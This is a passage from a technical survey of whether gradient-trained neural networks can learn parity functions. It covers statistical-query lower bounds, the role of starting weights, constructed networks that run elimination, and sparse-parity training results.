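None of this proves that ordinary SGD must fail. For a single example, the squared-loss gradient is (N(x) − y) times the vector of gⱼ(x). Anyone who knows the weights and the input can recover the label from this gradient, provided the vector is not zero. A list of such gradients therefore contains the same equations as the original data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) raises this objection to the variance bound, which it calls a strong intuition but not a proof that SGD cannot learn parity. Carefully constructed networks can even use SGD to carry out elimination, as the next section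 explains. For ordinary networks with random starting weights, the evidence that SGD fails comes from comparing signal with noise and from experiments.

### Why removing bad local minima does not help

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, from September 2026, shows that parity can be hard to learn even when there are no bad local minima, which are a common explanation for failed training. At a bad local minimum, every small change to the weights increases the loss, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. The paper studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of small multiplication tables with adjustable entries. These networks can represent every parity, so the SQ bound applies to them too.

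The main theorem covers weights whose sum of squares is the smallest possible for the function they compute. If such weights are at a local minimum of the squared loss over all inputs, their loss is 0, so the network matches the rule on every input. This holds for every rule the network can represent. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the condition on the weights if it holds at the start. Without that condition, a continuous path still leads from any imperfect solution to one with lower loss, and the loss never rises along the way. The main theorem was checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

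Training can be difficult because the loss may barely decrease at first, even along a path that lowers it. The paper considers the parity of all n bits, for n a power of 2, and a network whose adjustable entries all equal 1/2. This network gives both labels the same score on every input. All the slopes are 0 at this point, but it is a saddle point because the loss decreases in some directions. Within a small distance r of the point, the loss can decrease by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1).

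This exponent comes from the number of nodes that have to change before the network's output correlates with the label, which is the parity of all n bits. The tree has n/2 nodes at the bottom, each of which reads two input bits. At the starting point, none of them responds to the parity of its pair, and the node at the top does not favor either label. The correlation contains a product of n/2 + 1 small changes, one for each of these nodes, so it is zero if any node stays the same.

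For n = 64 and r = 0.1, the factor r^(n/2+1) is 10⁻³³. The gradient contains only first derivatives, and curvature methods add second derivatives, but here no derivative up to order n/2 = 32 shows a way to decrease the loss.

The result describes only one point in the loss landscape of one kind of network, and the paper gives examples in which bad local minima appear when its assumptions fail. The paper does not show how often training reaches such a flat region. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also concluded that local minima did not cause the failures they observed, but they doubted that saddle points did either and pointed to gradients with too little information. The two accounts are compatible, because a very flat saddle point is one place where gradients contain almost no information about how to reduce the loss.

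Restarting from new random weights, a standard remedy for bad local minima, is unlikely to help with dense parities because the variance bound applies at every choice of weights.

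## Where the impossibility argument stops applying

The lower bounds for gradient training rest on three assumptions:

- Each update comes from an average over very many inputs, and that average contains some error from rounding or added noise.
- The secret comes from a large class, such as all 2ⁿ parities.
- The starting weights do not depend on the secret.

If the starting weights may depend on the secret, the task is trivial, because the network can start with the right weights. Dropping either of the other assumptions also makes learning possible, but the known methods need specially chosen starting weights.

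*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* gives a version of the lower bound with explicit limits, for gradient descent on the full average. For all sufficiently large n, a network of polynomial size cannot learn random parities with accuracy 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) if

- training takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps,
- the learning rate and the entries of the gradient are at most 2^(n/10), and
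- every update includes Gaussian noise with variance at least 2^(−n/10).

The proof depends on each of these limits. An exponentially large network could contain a separate part for every possible secret, and a long enough run could reach the right weights by chance. A huge learning rate or unbounded derivatives could amplify the tiny signal. Without noise, parts of the network could start exactly at a local maximum of the loss, where even a tiny change in the weights would grow.

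### Training on one example at a time

In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon studied SGD that uses one example per step, so there is no averaging. They showed that if some algorithm learns a class of rules in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, this form of SGD reaches almost the same accuracy on some network of polynomial size. A program can construct this network and its starting weights in polynomial time without knowing the secret. For parities, the accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

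Some of the network's weights serve as memory, and the rest form a circuit that reads the memory and the current example and computes the values the algorithm would store next. The circuit also controls how strongly the output depends on each memory weight, so that the SGD update writes those values to memory and leaves the circuit unchanged. For parity, the memory can hold the stored rows of Gaussian elimination.

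Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, use a simple model to show how an update can store data. With inputs and labels written as 0 and 1, let the output be

f(x) = 1 − (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

and start all the weights at 0, so that the model predicts 1 for every input. With the loss ½(f(x) − y)² and a step size of 1, an example with label 1 changes nothing, while an example with label 0 changes each wᵢ to xᵢ. After the input 0110 with label 0, the weights are 0, 1, 1, 0, an exact copy of the input. A similar model that starts by predicting 0 stores examples with label 1.

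Elimination can work with only the examples of label 1, because the inputs with label 1 span the whole space unless the secret is all zeros. Some other algorithms need random bits, which Abbe and Sandon supply as extra inputs.

The construction needs only finite precision, since it still works if every weight shifts by up to 1/(n²t) at every step, where t is the number of examples. For n = 100 and t = 250, the allowed shift is 4 × 10⁻⁷.

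The variance bound in the previous section does not rule out this construction, because the bound limits only what the full average reveals about the secret, and the constructed network stores individual examples.

Two limits remain even when SGD trains on one example at a time. The first is network size. Raz's memory theorem implies that a network with far fewer than n²/log n weights, each stored to polynomial precision, cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples. Abbe and Sandon note that about n² weights in O(log n) layers are enough. The second limit is the number of weights that change at each step. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, SGD cannot learn parities within 2^(n/24) steps if each step changes far fewer than n/log n weights of O(log n) bits each. Each example gives an equation of n bits, so such a step cannot store a typical one.

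### How large a batch can be

Abbe and colleagues then worked out how much averaging the construction can tolerate. In their model, every step uses a new batch of B examples. The training method limits each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ, with an error of at most 3ρ/4.

In the simple model above, a batch of B examples changes wᵢ to the fraction of the batch that has label 0 and xᵢ = 1. This fraction is a multiple of 1/B, so the exact count can be recovered if the error is less than 1/(2B). The full construction has to turn such counts into gradients, which requires four times the precision and gives the condition ρ < 1/(8B).

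Counts do not show which bits belong to the same example, but the learner can extract one complete example from a series of batches. It treats the label as the first bit and builds up a string, starting from an empty one:

1. In a new batch, count the examples that begin with the current string. Also count how many of them have a 1 at each later position.
2. If exactly one example matches, these counts spell out its remaining bits, and the extraction is complete.
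3. If several match, extend the string by 0 or 1 at random, in proportion to how many of the matching examples continue with each. Then return to step 1.
4. If none match, return to step 1 with the same string.

With uniform inputs and batches of 64, a given six-bit string matches one example per batch on average, so the learner usually reads most of a 100-bit input at once. The extracted examples follow the original distribution, and Gaussian elimination can use them like any others.

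In the table, T is the number of steps, p is the number of weights, δ is the allowed increase in error, and C is an unspecified constant.

| Batch size and precision | What SGD can learn with a suitable network |
|---|---|
| Bρ < 1/8 | Anything that some method can learn from examples, including parities |
| Between the two conditions | Unknown |
| Bρ² > C log(Tp/δ) | Only what statistical queries can learn, which excludes parities |

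For efficient algorithms, the model can be a neural network of polynomial size if ρ is also below 1/12. With ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, the first condition allows batches of up to 127 examples, while the second requires more than a million times C log(Tp/δ) examples, so there is a wide gap between the two.

Training on the same m examples at every step gives a similar result. If ρ < 1/(8m), full-batch gradient descent can do anything that some method can do with m examples. For n = 1,000 and m = 1,020, that takes only 13 bits of precision. Random batches are therefore not essential. Full-batch descent provably falls back to the power of statistical queries when

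mρ² > C(Tp log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ))

The right-hand side grows in proportion to the number of weights and steps, so a larger network or a longer run might escape this limit. No one yet knows whether full-batch training at a fixed precision can imitate every method that learns from examples.

### Why ordinary networks do not run elimination

Ordinary training usually has enough precision. If the gradients fill the range from −1 to 1, a rounding error ρ of 2⁻²⁴ satisfies Bρ < 1/8 for batch sizes B up to about two million. But random starting weights don't implement Gaussian elimination. Each update changes most of the weights by a small multiple of the gradient, and an ordinary network has no mechanism for storing the examples separately and combining them as equations.

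Abbe and colleagues do not think modern deep learning behaves like their constructions, which need extremely particular starting weights. They also explain why no single network can learn everything that is learnable. For any efficiently computable function, a program that always returns that function counts as a learning method, so a network that matched every learning method would learn every efficiently computable function. Standard cryptographic assumptions rule this out. Even a mild restriction on the starting weights, such as requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero, can greatly reduce what gradient training can learn.

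The 2020 construction is a counterexample to a broader claim sometimes made, that SGD cannot train any network of polynomial size to learn a random parity in polynomial time, whatever its architecture, starting weights or batch size. The informal argument for this claim is that sampling noise drowns out the tiny signal in each update. Its proponents concede that it is an intuition, not a full proof, and that it relies on updates being noisy and using only averages over examples. The argument therefore doesn't cover a batch of one, which involves no averaging.

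The claim is correct for training on averages over many examples at limited precision, where no new architecture can help. The secret must also be random or unknown.

### When the target is a single known function

The class argument doesn't apply to the parity of all n bits, because there is only one such function. A statistical query learner can return it without making any queries. Parities of nearly all bits also form small classes, since choosing the k members of S is the same as choosing the n − k positions to leave out. For n = 50 and k = 48, there are 1,225 candidates, and 31 correctly labeled examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one.

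Random starting weights make all sets of the same size equally hard, so a network that fails on most sets of n/2 positions fails on each of them. This argument does not apply to the full parity, which uses the only set of n positions. Whether a network learns the full parity depends heavily on the starting weights.

Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, chose starting weights for rules that depend only on c, the number of ones in the input. Their network has 4n + 2 hidden ReLU units. Half of them give every input bit the weight +1 and the other half −1, with biases of size 0, ½, 1 and so on up to n. The output weights start at 0.

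Every hidden unit initially depends only on c, so the hidden layer produces only n + 1 different responses to the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For any rule that depends only on c, some weighted sum of the units gives the correct label, and training mainly has to find those weights. SGD with the hinge loss does this much like the perceptron algorithm, a classic method for learning a weighted vote.

Nachum and Yehudayoff proved that for any input distribution, on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples and polynomially many updates are enough to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Training adjusts both layers, but the proof uses steps of order 1/n⁶, which keep the hidden layer close to its starting weights. In experiments with n = 30, training with much larger steps fitted the training data faster but predicted new inputs poorly. With random starting weights and n = 20, the network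 fitted small samples of the full parity without generalizing, and had trouble fitting larger ones.

This initialization contains a strong hint about the rule because it treats all bits alike. If the true rule leaves out one of 50 bits and the hidden layer barely moves, even the best output weights give only about 56% accuracy, because the count c determines the full parity but gives little information about the value of the omitted bit.

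### Starting weights of +1 and −1

Random signs also work as starting weights, so the weights in a unit need not all have the same sign. When inputs are written as signs and a unit has weights of +1 or −1 and no bias, its total is n minus twice the number of positions where the input and the weights disagree. Flipping any input bit changes the total by 2 and flips the full parity, so the parity alternates as the total goes from n to n − 2 to n − 4.

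This makes the unit useful at the start of training. A value that is 1 when the unit's total is positive and 0 otherwise is correlated with the full parity. For n = 100, the average of their product over all inputs has size 0.04, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With Gaussian weights, flipping different bits changes the total by different amounts, so the alternating pattern disappears. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for a parity of k bits, the average square of the same quantity over Gaussian weights is below 6e^(−k/4). For k = 100, its typical size is therefore less than 0.00001.

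Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, used this difference to derive results about training. They considered parities that leave out at most a fixed number of bits. Their networks have one hidden layer with random weights of +1 and −1, suitable biases, and output weights that start at 0. Training changes only the output weights and uses the correlation loss, −y·N(x).

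One step on the full average gradient sets each output weight in proportion to its unit's correlation with the target. For the full parity, on the order of n⁴ ReLU units are enough for the network to be right on every input with high probability, or n² if each unit's value is capped at 5. If the target leaves out *a* of the n bits, the proof uses n^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉) ReLU units, where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. SGD with any batch size also succeeds in polynomially many steps. For the full parity, a similar result holds for SGD with the hinge loss when both layers are trained.

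The hinge-loss result still holds if the starting weights are perturbed by Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ is at most a constant divided by n. If that constant is small, the combined effect of all n perturbations is usually less than the gap of 2 between neighboring totals, so the alternating pattern remains.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the correlation loss, noisy gradient descent on the full average cannot learn the full parity when σ is above a certain constant. With purely Gaussian weights, it cannot learn any fixed parity of at least n/2 bits. In both cases, accuracy stays exponentially close to 50% unless the width, the number of steps or the learning rate is exponential in n, or the noise is exponentially small or large.

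The proof compares the gradient for the actual target with the gradient for random labels and averages their squared distance over the starting weights. In the previous section, the variance bound kept the weights fixed and averaged over secrets. Averaging over weights instead makes the argument work for a single function. If the average squared distance is at most ε, and stays so when Gaussian noise shifts the weights as far as it could in T steps, the final accuracy is at most

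1/2 + T√ε/(2τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each gradient.

Abbe and colleagues also trained deeper networks, with three hidden layers, on inputs of length n = 50, using SGD with the hinge loss and batches of 64. Accuracy on the full parity fell as σ increased. At σ = 0.1 and 0.2, the networks still learned something, but with longer inputs they did not. Training also failed when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when a fifth or more of the ±1 weights were set to 0. A first-layer unit with a zero weight does not depend on the corresponding input bit, so its initial correlation with the full parity is exactly 0.

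### The hardness proof for fixed parities

Shoshani and Shamir independently proved that training fails for any fixed parity with enough members, including the full parity. Their network also has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts from Gaussian weights. They use the full average of the correlation loss over uniform inputs and add Gaussian noise at every step. Write N for the width and σ for the standard deviation of both the starting weights and the noise. The theorem requires n ≥ 30 and

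k ≥ 72 · max{ln(6Nnσ), ln(5Nnσ²(T + 1))}

After T steps with step size h, the loss is then within e^(−k/18) of 0, except with probability at most (h√T/(2σ) + T + 2)e^(−k/18). A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0, and a perfect network has a loss of −1.

The proof shows that the gradient is tiny for almost all Gaussian weights, so training is nearly indistinguishable from a random walk. The constants are loose, though. For the full parity, with 2,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps and σ = 1, the theorem applies only from about 1,870 input bits, but in experiments, training from random starting weights already failed with 20 bits.

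The positive and negative results are compatible because they assume different starting weights:

| Starting weights in the hidden layer | Rule | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 or all −1 in each unit, with stepped biases | Any rule that depends only on the number of ones | SGD, hinge loss, very small steps | Learns |
| Random +1 and −1 | Parity of all but a fixed number of bits | Output layer only, correlation loss | Learns |
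| Random +1 and −1, with perturbations of order 1/n | Parity of all n bits | SGD, hinge loss | Learns |
| Random +1 and −1, with perturbations above a constant | Parity of all n bits | Noisy descent on the full average, correlation loss | Fails |
| Gaussian | Any fixed parity with enough members | Noisy descent on the full average, correlation loss | Fails |

The gradient can be large near weights that are a constant multiple of a vector of +1s and −1s, yet tiny on average over a Gaussian distribution, because such weights are very rare under that distribution. No theorem yet covers perturbations between order 1/n and a constant.

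Neither hardness proof covers SGD with small batches. Shoshani and Shamir's result for the squared loss covers only a network with a single ReLU unit. When k is even and at least 4, suitable weights bring this network's loss at least 1/(8k²) below 1, but noisy gradient descent achieves only an exponentially small reduction. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that SGD also fails on parities for an extremely broad class of architectures. The networks that carry out elimination are exceptions, so this class cannot include every architecture with every choice of starting weights, and nobody has yet determined its boundary.

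## Training a network when only a few bits matter

The lower bounds on gradient training are much weaker when k is small, because only C(n,k) of the 2ⁿ parities depend on exactly k bits. For fixed k that number grows as n^k, so the statistical query bound requires only that the number of queries divided by τ² be at least of order n^k. With n = 50 there are 19,600 possible sets of 3 bits, few enough for ordinary training to find the right one, and about 10¹⁰ sets of 10 bits. A run of 100,000 steps with 32 fresh examples per step processes 3.2 million examples, which is about 160 times the number of sets for k = 3 and about a three-thousandth of the number for k = 10.

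Nearly all the results below concern training on new examples at every step, where the network has no fixed training set to memorize.

### Networks that learn sparse parities

The experiments that established this are from 2022. Barak and colleagues trained networks on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with k = 2, 3 and 4. They used batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three loss functions, and starting weights from uniform, Gaussian and random-sign distributions. Their 15 main architectures were of three kinds:

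- networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, using either the ReLU or the function z^k
- single units with an oscillating function such as a sine wave, which can represent a parity on their own
- "PolyNets", which multiply k weighted sums of the inputs together

For every combination, at least 20% of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps, using at least one of four learning rates. The 20% threshold is low, but nearly all runs succeeded when the batches were large enough. Transformers, the architecture used in language models, also learned the task, but they needed batches of at least 16 and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

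The number of steps stayed below c·n^(αk), where c and α are small constants that depend on the architecture. Training took less time when k was smaller, even though nothing in the networks or their starting weights favored small sets. In a finer series, with n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8, the steps followed a power law for small n, but the exponent rose as n grew, so the fitted curves are unreliable for much longer inputs.

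Training is still not a good way to find S. For n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets, and exhaustive search can identify the right one from about 35 clean examples in well under a second.

### Where the signal comes from

The information about S is already in the gradient at the starting weights, and one ReLU unit is enough to show it. Suppose that n is odd, inputs and labels are signs, all the weights equal 1, there is no bias, and the loss is −y·N(x). The unit is active when more than half of the inputs are +1. Write a(x) = 1 when it is active and a(x) = 0 otherwise. A step on the full average gradient then changes weight i by the step size times

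gᵢ = E[y · xᵢ · a(x)]

If i is in S, the two copies of xᵢ cancel and y·xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 bits in S; otherwise, it is a parity of k + 1 bits. The weights on the bits in S therefore change in proportion to the unit's correlation with a parity of k − 1 bits.

When n = 51 and S = {1, 2}, g₁ for the first weight is the average of x₂·a(x). Bit 2 affects whether the unit is active only when the other 50 bits are tied, which has probability C(50,25)/2⁵⁰ = 0.112. This gives g₁ = 0.112/2 = 0.056.

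For weight 3, which is irrelevant, g₃ is the average of x₁x₂x₃·a(x). Let R be the sum of the remaining 48 inputs. Adding up the eight possible sign patterns of the first three bits leaves

g₃ = ¼ [P(R = 2) − P(R = 0)] = ¼ (0.1100 − 0.1146) = −0.0011

The two probabilities nearly cancel, so the relevant weights move 49 times as far as the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with the parities are its Fourier coefficients. For even k, they derive exact values from known formulas for the majority function, and the ratio of the two sizes is (n − k)/(k − 1).

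The table gives these values for n = 51. The last column is the batch size at which the sampling error in one gradient entry equals the signal on a relevant weight.

| k | Relevant weight | Irrelevant weight | Ratio | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 49 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 16 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 9 | 93 million |

The required batch size grows as n^(k−1). Once the batch is several times larger than this, the k largest gradient entries correspond to the members of S, even though a single ReLU unit cannot represent the parity.

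When k is odd and at least 3, this unit gets no signal. Flipping every input switches the unit between active and inactive but leaves a parity of an even number of bits unchanged, so the correlations between the two are 0. Adding a bias breaks this symmetry, and Barak and colleagues found that some of their setups fail without one.

The choice of nonlinear function matters too. A ReLU switches on abruptly, so its slope correlates with parities of many sizes. The slope of z² is linear in the inputs and correlates only with single bits, so a single hidden layer of z² units gets a zero gradient whenever k is above 2. A second such layer can combine pairs from the first. Networks with two such layers succeeded within 20,000 steps in all ten runs at each setting with k up to 4 and n up to 30.

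Barak and colleagues use the gap to prove that training succeeds for a network with random signs as starting weights and about k·2^k·log(k/ε) hidden units. The first step uses a batch of order n^k log(n/ε) and weight decay strong enough to erase the starting weights, leaving only the gradient. In a unit whose starting weights on S all had the right sign, the new weights on S are nearly equal and the others are close to 0. About one unit in 2^k starts with the right signs, which is why the width includes a factor of 2^k. With suitable biases, these units can be combined into a function that zigzags as the number of ones in S increases, and the remaining steps train only the output layer to combine them. The theorem covers even k and odd n, with n larger than about k⁴.

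### What happens while the loss is flat

With small batches, a single gradient is almost all noise. Over t steps, the noise moves each weight a distance that grows as √t, while the small but consistent signal moves the relevant weights a distance that grows as t. Accuracy stays near 50% until the relevant weights stand out from the others, then rises quickly.

A simplified PolyNet shows why the rise is so sudden. Its inputs form k equal blocks, each containing one member of S, and it multiplies together one weighted sum per block. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps, the irrelevant weights never change. Each relevant weight v grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1, so

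dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1. The network predicts well only once v is comparable to the random sum of the other inputs in its block. The error stays above 49% for roughly 70% of the time needed to reach perfect accuracy with blocks of 100 bits, and for 97% of that time with blocks of 10,000 bits. Barak and colleagues proved that for every k ≥ 3, this fraction approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

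Several experimental results contradict the idea that the long plateau and sudden jump come from blind search, with the weights wandering until they happen to hit on S. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million runs of one setup, none finished far ahead of the rest. Runs that shared starting weights but saw different examples took similar numbers of steps. When Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million units, for k = 3 and n up to 50, the training time leveled off, whereas extra guesses would have reduced it in proportion.

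Several quantities show progress that the loss does not. When S is known, the simplest is the size of the relevant weights compared with the others. Another is the Fourier gap at the current weights. Computing it requires averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs, so it is practical only for small n. In runs with a single sine unit, the gap was positive at the start and grew during training, which the theory does not yet explain.

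For someone who does not know S, the most useful measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. With uninformative labels, this change comes only from noise, and Barak and colleagues could distinguish it from the faster growth in runs on real parity labels. Someone with a run stuck at 50% can repeat it with shuffled labels and compare the two curves. This measure is unnecessary for some networks, such as those with 1,000 units of the z^k type trained with large batches, because their error falls steadily from the beginning.

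Wrong labels slow this kind of learning but don't stop it. Flipping each label with probability η multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η, so at η = 0.49 the gap is a fiftieth as large and takes about 2,500 times as many examples to detect. Barak and colleagues still trained networks to learn parities at that noise rate with n = 50 and k = 3. The networks therefore can't be doing something like Gaussian elimination, which fails when even a few labels are wrong.

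Barak and colleagues hypothesize that the exponent rises at larger n because SGD changes the weights at every step. Averaging works best if the weights stay fixed until enough examples have accumulated, but SGD computes each gradient on a slightly different network. If they are right, larger batches or smaller steps should help on longer inputs.

### Matching the lower bound

The proof for ReLU networks uses far more examples than the lower bound requires. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) closed most of this gap with sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. Their version treats entries below a threshold as 0 and also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step.

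Their network has one hidden layer with the function z^k. The starting weights are random signs, and the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1. With this function the average gradient is exactly 0 on the irrelevant weights. On a relevant weight it is k! times the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, with the sign of the output weight. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. In about half of the units, the output weight equals the product of the starting signs on S. There, the push on each relevant weight exactly offsets the shrinkage, so these weights stay at +1 or −1.
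2. In the other units, the push has the opposite sign, and the relevant weights shrink toward 0.
3. All irrelevant weights shrink by the same fraction at every step. With n = 50, k = 3 and a shrinkage of 10% per step, they fall below n^(−4) after 149 steps.
4. The surviving units add up to a multiple of the parity. For k = 2, they contribute (x₁ + x₂)² with a positive sign and (x₁ − x₂)² with a negative one, and the difference is 4x₁x₂.

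The batch size is n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors, because getting the signs right at the first step requires that many examples. The number of steps is of order k log n for a fixed step size, and the width is of order 5^k, independent of n. Kou and colleagues count the value each example provides for each first-layer weight as one query. The total number of queries is then n^k times a factor that depends on k and log n, in line with the statistical query bound. By the same count, the ReLU proof needs about n^(k+2) queries.

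The theorem describes growth rates and isn't useful for choosing batch sizes in practice. For n = 50, k = 3 and 90% confidence, its logarithmic factors alone multiply the batch size by several hundred thousand. Much smaller batches were enough in experiments. For n = 16 and k = 3, networks with 48 hidden units trained on batches of 256 averaged 97.8% accuracy. For n = 20 and k = 4, networks with 128 hidden units trained on batches of 2,048 averaged 96.9%.

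A bigger reservation is that the function z^k builds k into the network, so a user who doesn't know k would have to try several values. Kou and colleagues leave open whether the same count is possible with a ReLU. They also point out that sign SGD may work less well when the data come in an unknown coordinate system, because it treats each input position separately.

### Two relevant bits

For k = 2, ordinary training provably needs close to the smallest possible number of examples. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) analyzed a standard ReLU network with one hidden layer. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, a smooth loss similar to the hinge loss. The number of examples needed is n times a power of log n, and both the number of steps and the smallest width that suffices are powers of log n. Methods that keep the hidden layer's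 weights close to their starting values need about n² examples.

Early in training the network's output is close to 0, so the units hardly influence one another. In many units, the part of the first-layer weights on the two relevant bits grows exponentially. Once that part dominates, the units' output weights grow too, which makes their first-layer weights grow faster. Through this feedback, a small fraction of the units comes to determine the network's output, so most units do not need to align with the relevant bits.

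Glasgow's result is "near-optimal" only in comparison with methods that would behave the same if the input space were rotated. Such methods cannot exploit the fact that the relevant directions are single input positions, and they need about n examples. Exhaustive search, which is not restricted in this way, needs only about 2 log₂ n.

The guarantee also holds only for very long inputs. Kou and colleagues require the input length n to be at least exp((1/ε)^C) for an error of ε, where C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, an error of 10% would require inputs of about 22,000 bits.

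### The conjectured number of examples

In 2023 Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz conjectured that the number of examples SGD needs on a standard network depends on the leap of the target function, which is roughly the largest number of new bits that training has to discover at once. As Glasgow states the conjecture, SGD needs about n^max(L−1, 1) examples for a function of leap L, up to logarithmic factors. A k-sparse parity has leap k because no smaller group of its bits correlates with the label, so SGD would need about n^(k−1) examples when k is at least 2. With one example per step, this is also the number of steps.

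The proofs so far cover parts of this:

- For methods that learn only from noisy average correlations with the label, the trio proved a lower bound of order n^k queries. At n queries per example, Kou and colleagues translate this into n^(k−1) examples.
- For leap 1, the trio had already proved in 2022 that about n examples are enough if the layers train one after the other.
- For larger leaps, they reached the conjectured count with a modified SGD, again one layer at a time. By Kou and colleagues' account, that proof assumes Gaussian inputs, and it is unclear how to extend it to bits.
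- For uniform bits, the sign SGD theorem reaches n^(k−1) examples, and Glasgow's theorem does so for k = 2 with standard training.

No proof covers standard SGD on a ReLU network with n^(k−1) examples when k is 3 or more. The lower bound also doesn't fully cover SGD with small batches, which can use more than average correlations, as the networks built to run elimination show. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* treats the matter as more settled, stating that SGD on regular networks of fixed size cannot learn to predict a 3-bit parity even slightly better than chance from about n examples. This follows from the conjecture, but the proved bound supports it only for training that works from averages.

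Step counts are hard to compare without batch sizes. The conjecture involves n^(k−1) steps with one example each, and sign SGD takes k log n steps with n^(k−1) examples each, so the two use about the same amount of data.

### Trading width for precision and time

All these counts assume a width that does not grow quickly with n. According to Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*), a wider network can work with less precise gradients. Their network has one hidden layer and receives each gradient entry with an error of up to τ. If every entry it receives is 0, its first layer does not change.

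The relevant width is not the number of units, since a thousand copies of the same unit provide no more information than one. Singh and colleagues instead define an effective width R, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units to a given accuracy. For a fixed k, they prove that the smallest effective width that makes every k-sparse parity detectable is about

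R = n^(k−1) · τ²

up to logarithmic factors. This version ignores the signs of the weights, which do not affect the size of a parity's signal. Their bound for ordinary effective width is weaker by a factor of n.

In the construction that achieves this width, each hidden unit reads only a pool of s input bits. The signal in a unit's gradient is proportional to s^(−(k−1)/2), so smaller pools give stronger signals. But for every member of S, some pool must contain the other k − 1 members, which takes about (n/s)^(k−1) · log n pools. With k = 3, reducing the pools from 1,000 bits to 100 makes the signal 10 times stronger and multiplies the number of pools by about 100. The possible designs range from a few units that read all n bits and need very precise gradients to about n^(k−1) units that read a few bits each and can be trained with rough gradients.

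An earlier theorem by Benjamin Edelman and co-authors has a similar trade-off. As Kou and colleagues summarize it, starting each unit with weights on only a few inputs reduces the number of examples needed but requires a wider network.

This may explain why millions of extra units did not speed up training in the experiments of Barak and colleagues. Units that start from random signs differ only in those signs, so when the signs don't matter, a million units are equivalent to one. The units in those experiments had weights of varying sizes, but they also took every bit as input.

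To connect precision with training time, Singh and colleagues assume that averaging over m fresh examples gives τ² of about 1/m. The formula then becomes

m · R = n^(k−1)

again up to logarithmic factors. This step is exact only if the hidden layer stays fixed while the examples accumulate, so for real training it is an approximation. They tested it for k = 3 with 5, 7, 9 and 11 input bits by adding up an estimate of the effective width over all steps until the network was accurate. The total grew roughly as n², as predicted. Over this range n² increases less than fivefold, and the estimate is only an upper bound on the true effective width, so the test is weak evidence about longer inputs. In a separate experiment with 10 bits, a larger effective width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but beyond a certain point it no longer reduced the time to high test accuracy.

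The table collects the counts for a fixed k, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the error ε.

| k | Training | Examples | Steps | Width | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SGD on a standard ReLU network (Glasgow) | n | Powers of log n | Powers of log n | Proved |
| Even | One large step, then the output layer only (Barak and colleagues) | n^k per step | Polynomial in n | k·2^k | Proved |
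| Up to about √n | Sign SGD with the function z^k (Kou and colleagues) | n^(k−1) | k log n | 5^k | Proved |
| 2 or more | Any method limited to noisy average correlations | At least n^(k−1) | Any | Independent of n | Proved |
| 2 or more | SGD on standard networks, one example per step | n^(k−1) | n^(k−1) | Not specified | Conjectured |
| 2 or more | Gradient training with effective width R (Singh and colleagues) | n^(k−1)/R | Depends on batch size | R | Conjectured, from a proved bound on precision |
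| 3, with n from 5 to 11 | Gradient training (Singh and colleagues) | Not reported | About n² divided by the average effective width | Varied | Measured |
| 2 to 4, with n up to 30 | SGD on 15 architectures (Barak and colleagues) | Steps times batch size | At most 100,000 | 1 to 1,000 | Measured |

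## Telling memorised examples from a learned rule

A network trained on a fixed set of m examples can lower its loss by memorizing them, so a perfect training score may reflect only memorization. Memorizing examples does not lower the loss when training draws new ones at every step.

At n = 30, 1,000 stored examples cover about one millionth of the 2³⁰ possible inputs. A lookup table that contains them and guesses on the rest is right on 50.00005% of inputs. Covering 1% takes more than ten million examples, and each additional input bit doubles that number.

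### Why similar inputs do not help

On many tasks, a model can predict well by giving a new input the label of the most similar stored inputs. This works when small changes to the input rarely change the label, but with parity, flipping a single bit in S always changes the label.

A model can score slightly above chance on a sparse parity without finding the rule, by copying the label of the closest stored input. With 1,000 random examples at n = 30, the closest stored input usually differs from a new one in six or seven bits, and the two labels agree if an even number of those bits belong to S. When S has three members, often none of the differing bits belong to S, and copying gives about 58% accuracy. When S has 15 members, copying gives about 50%.

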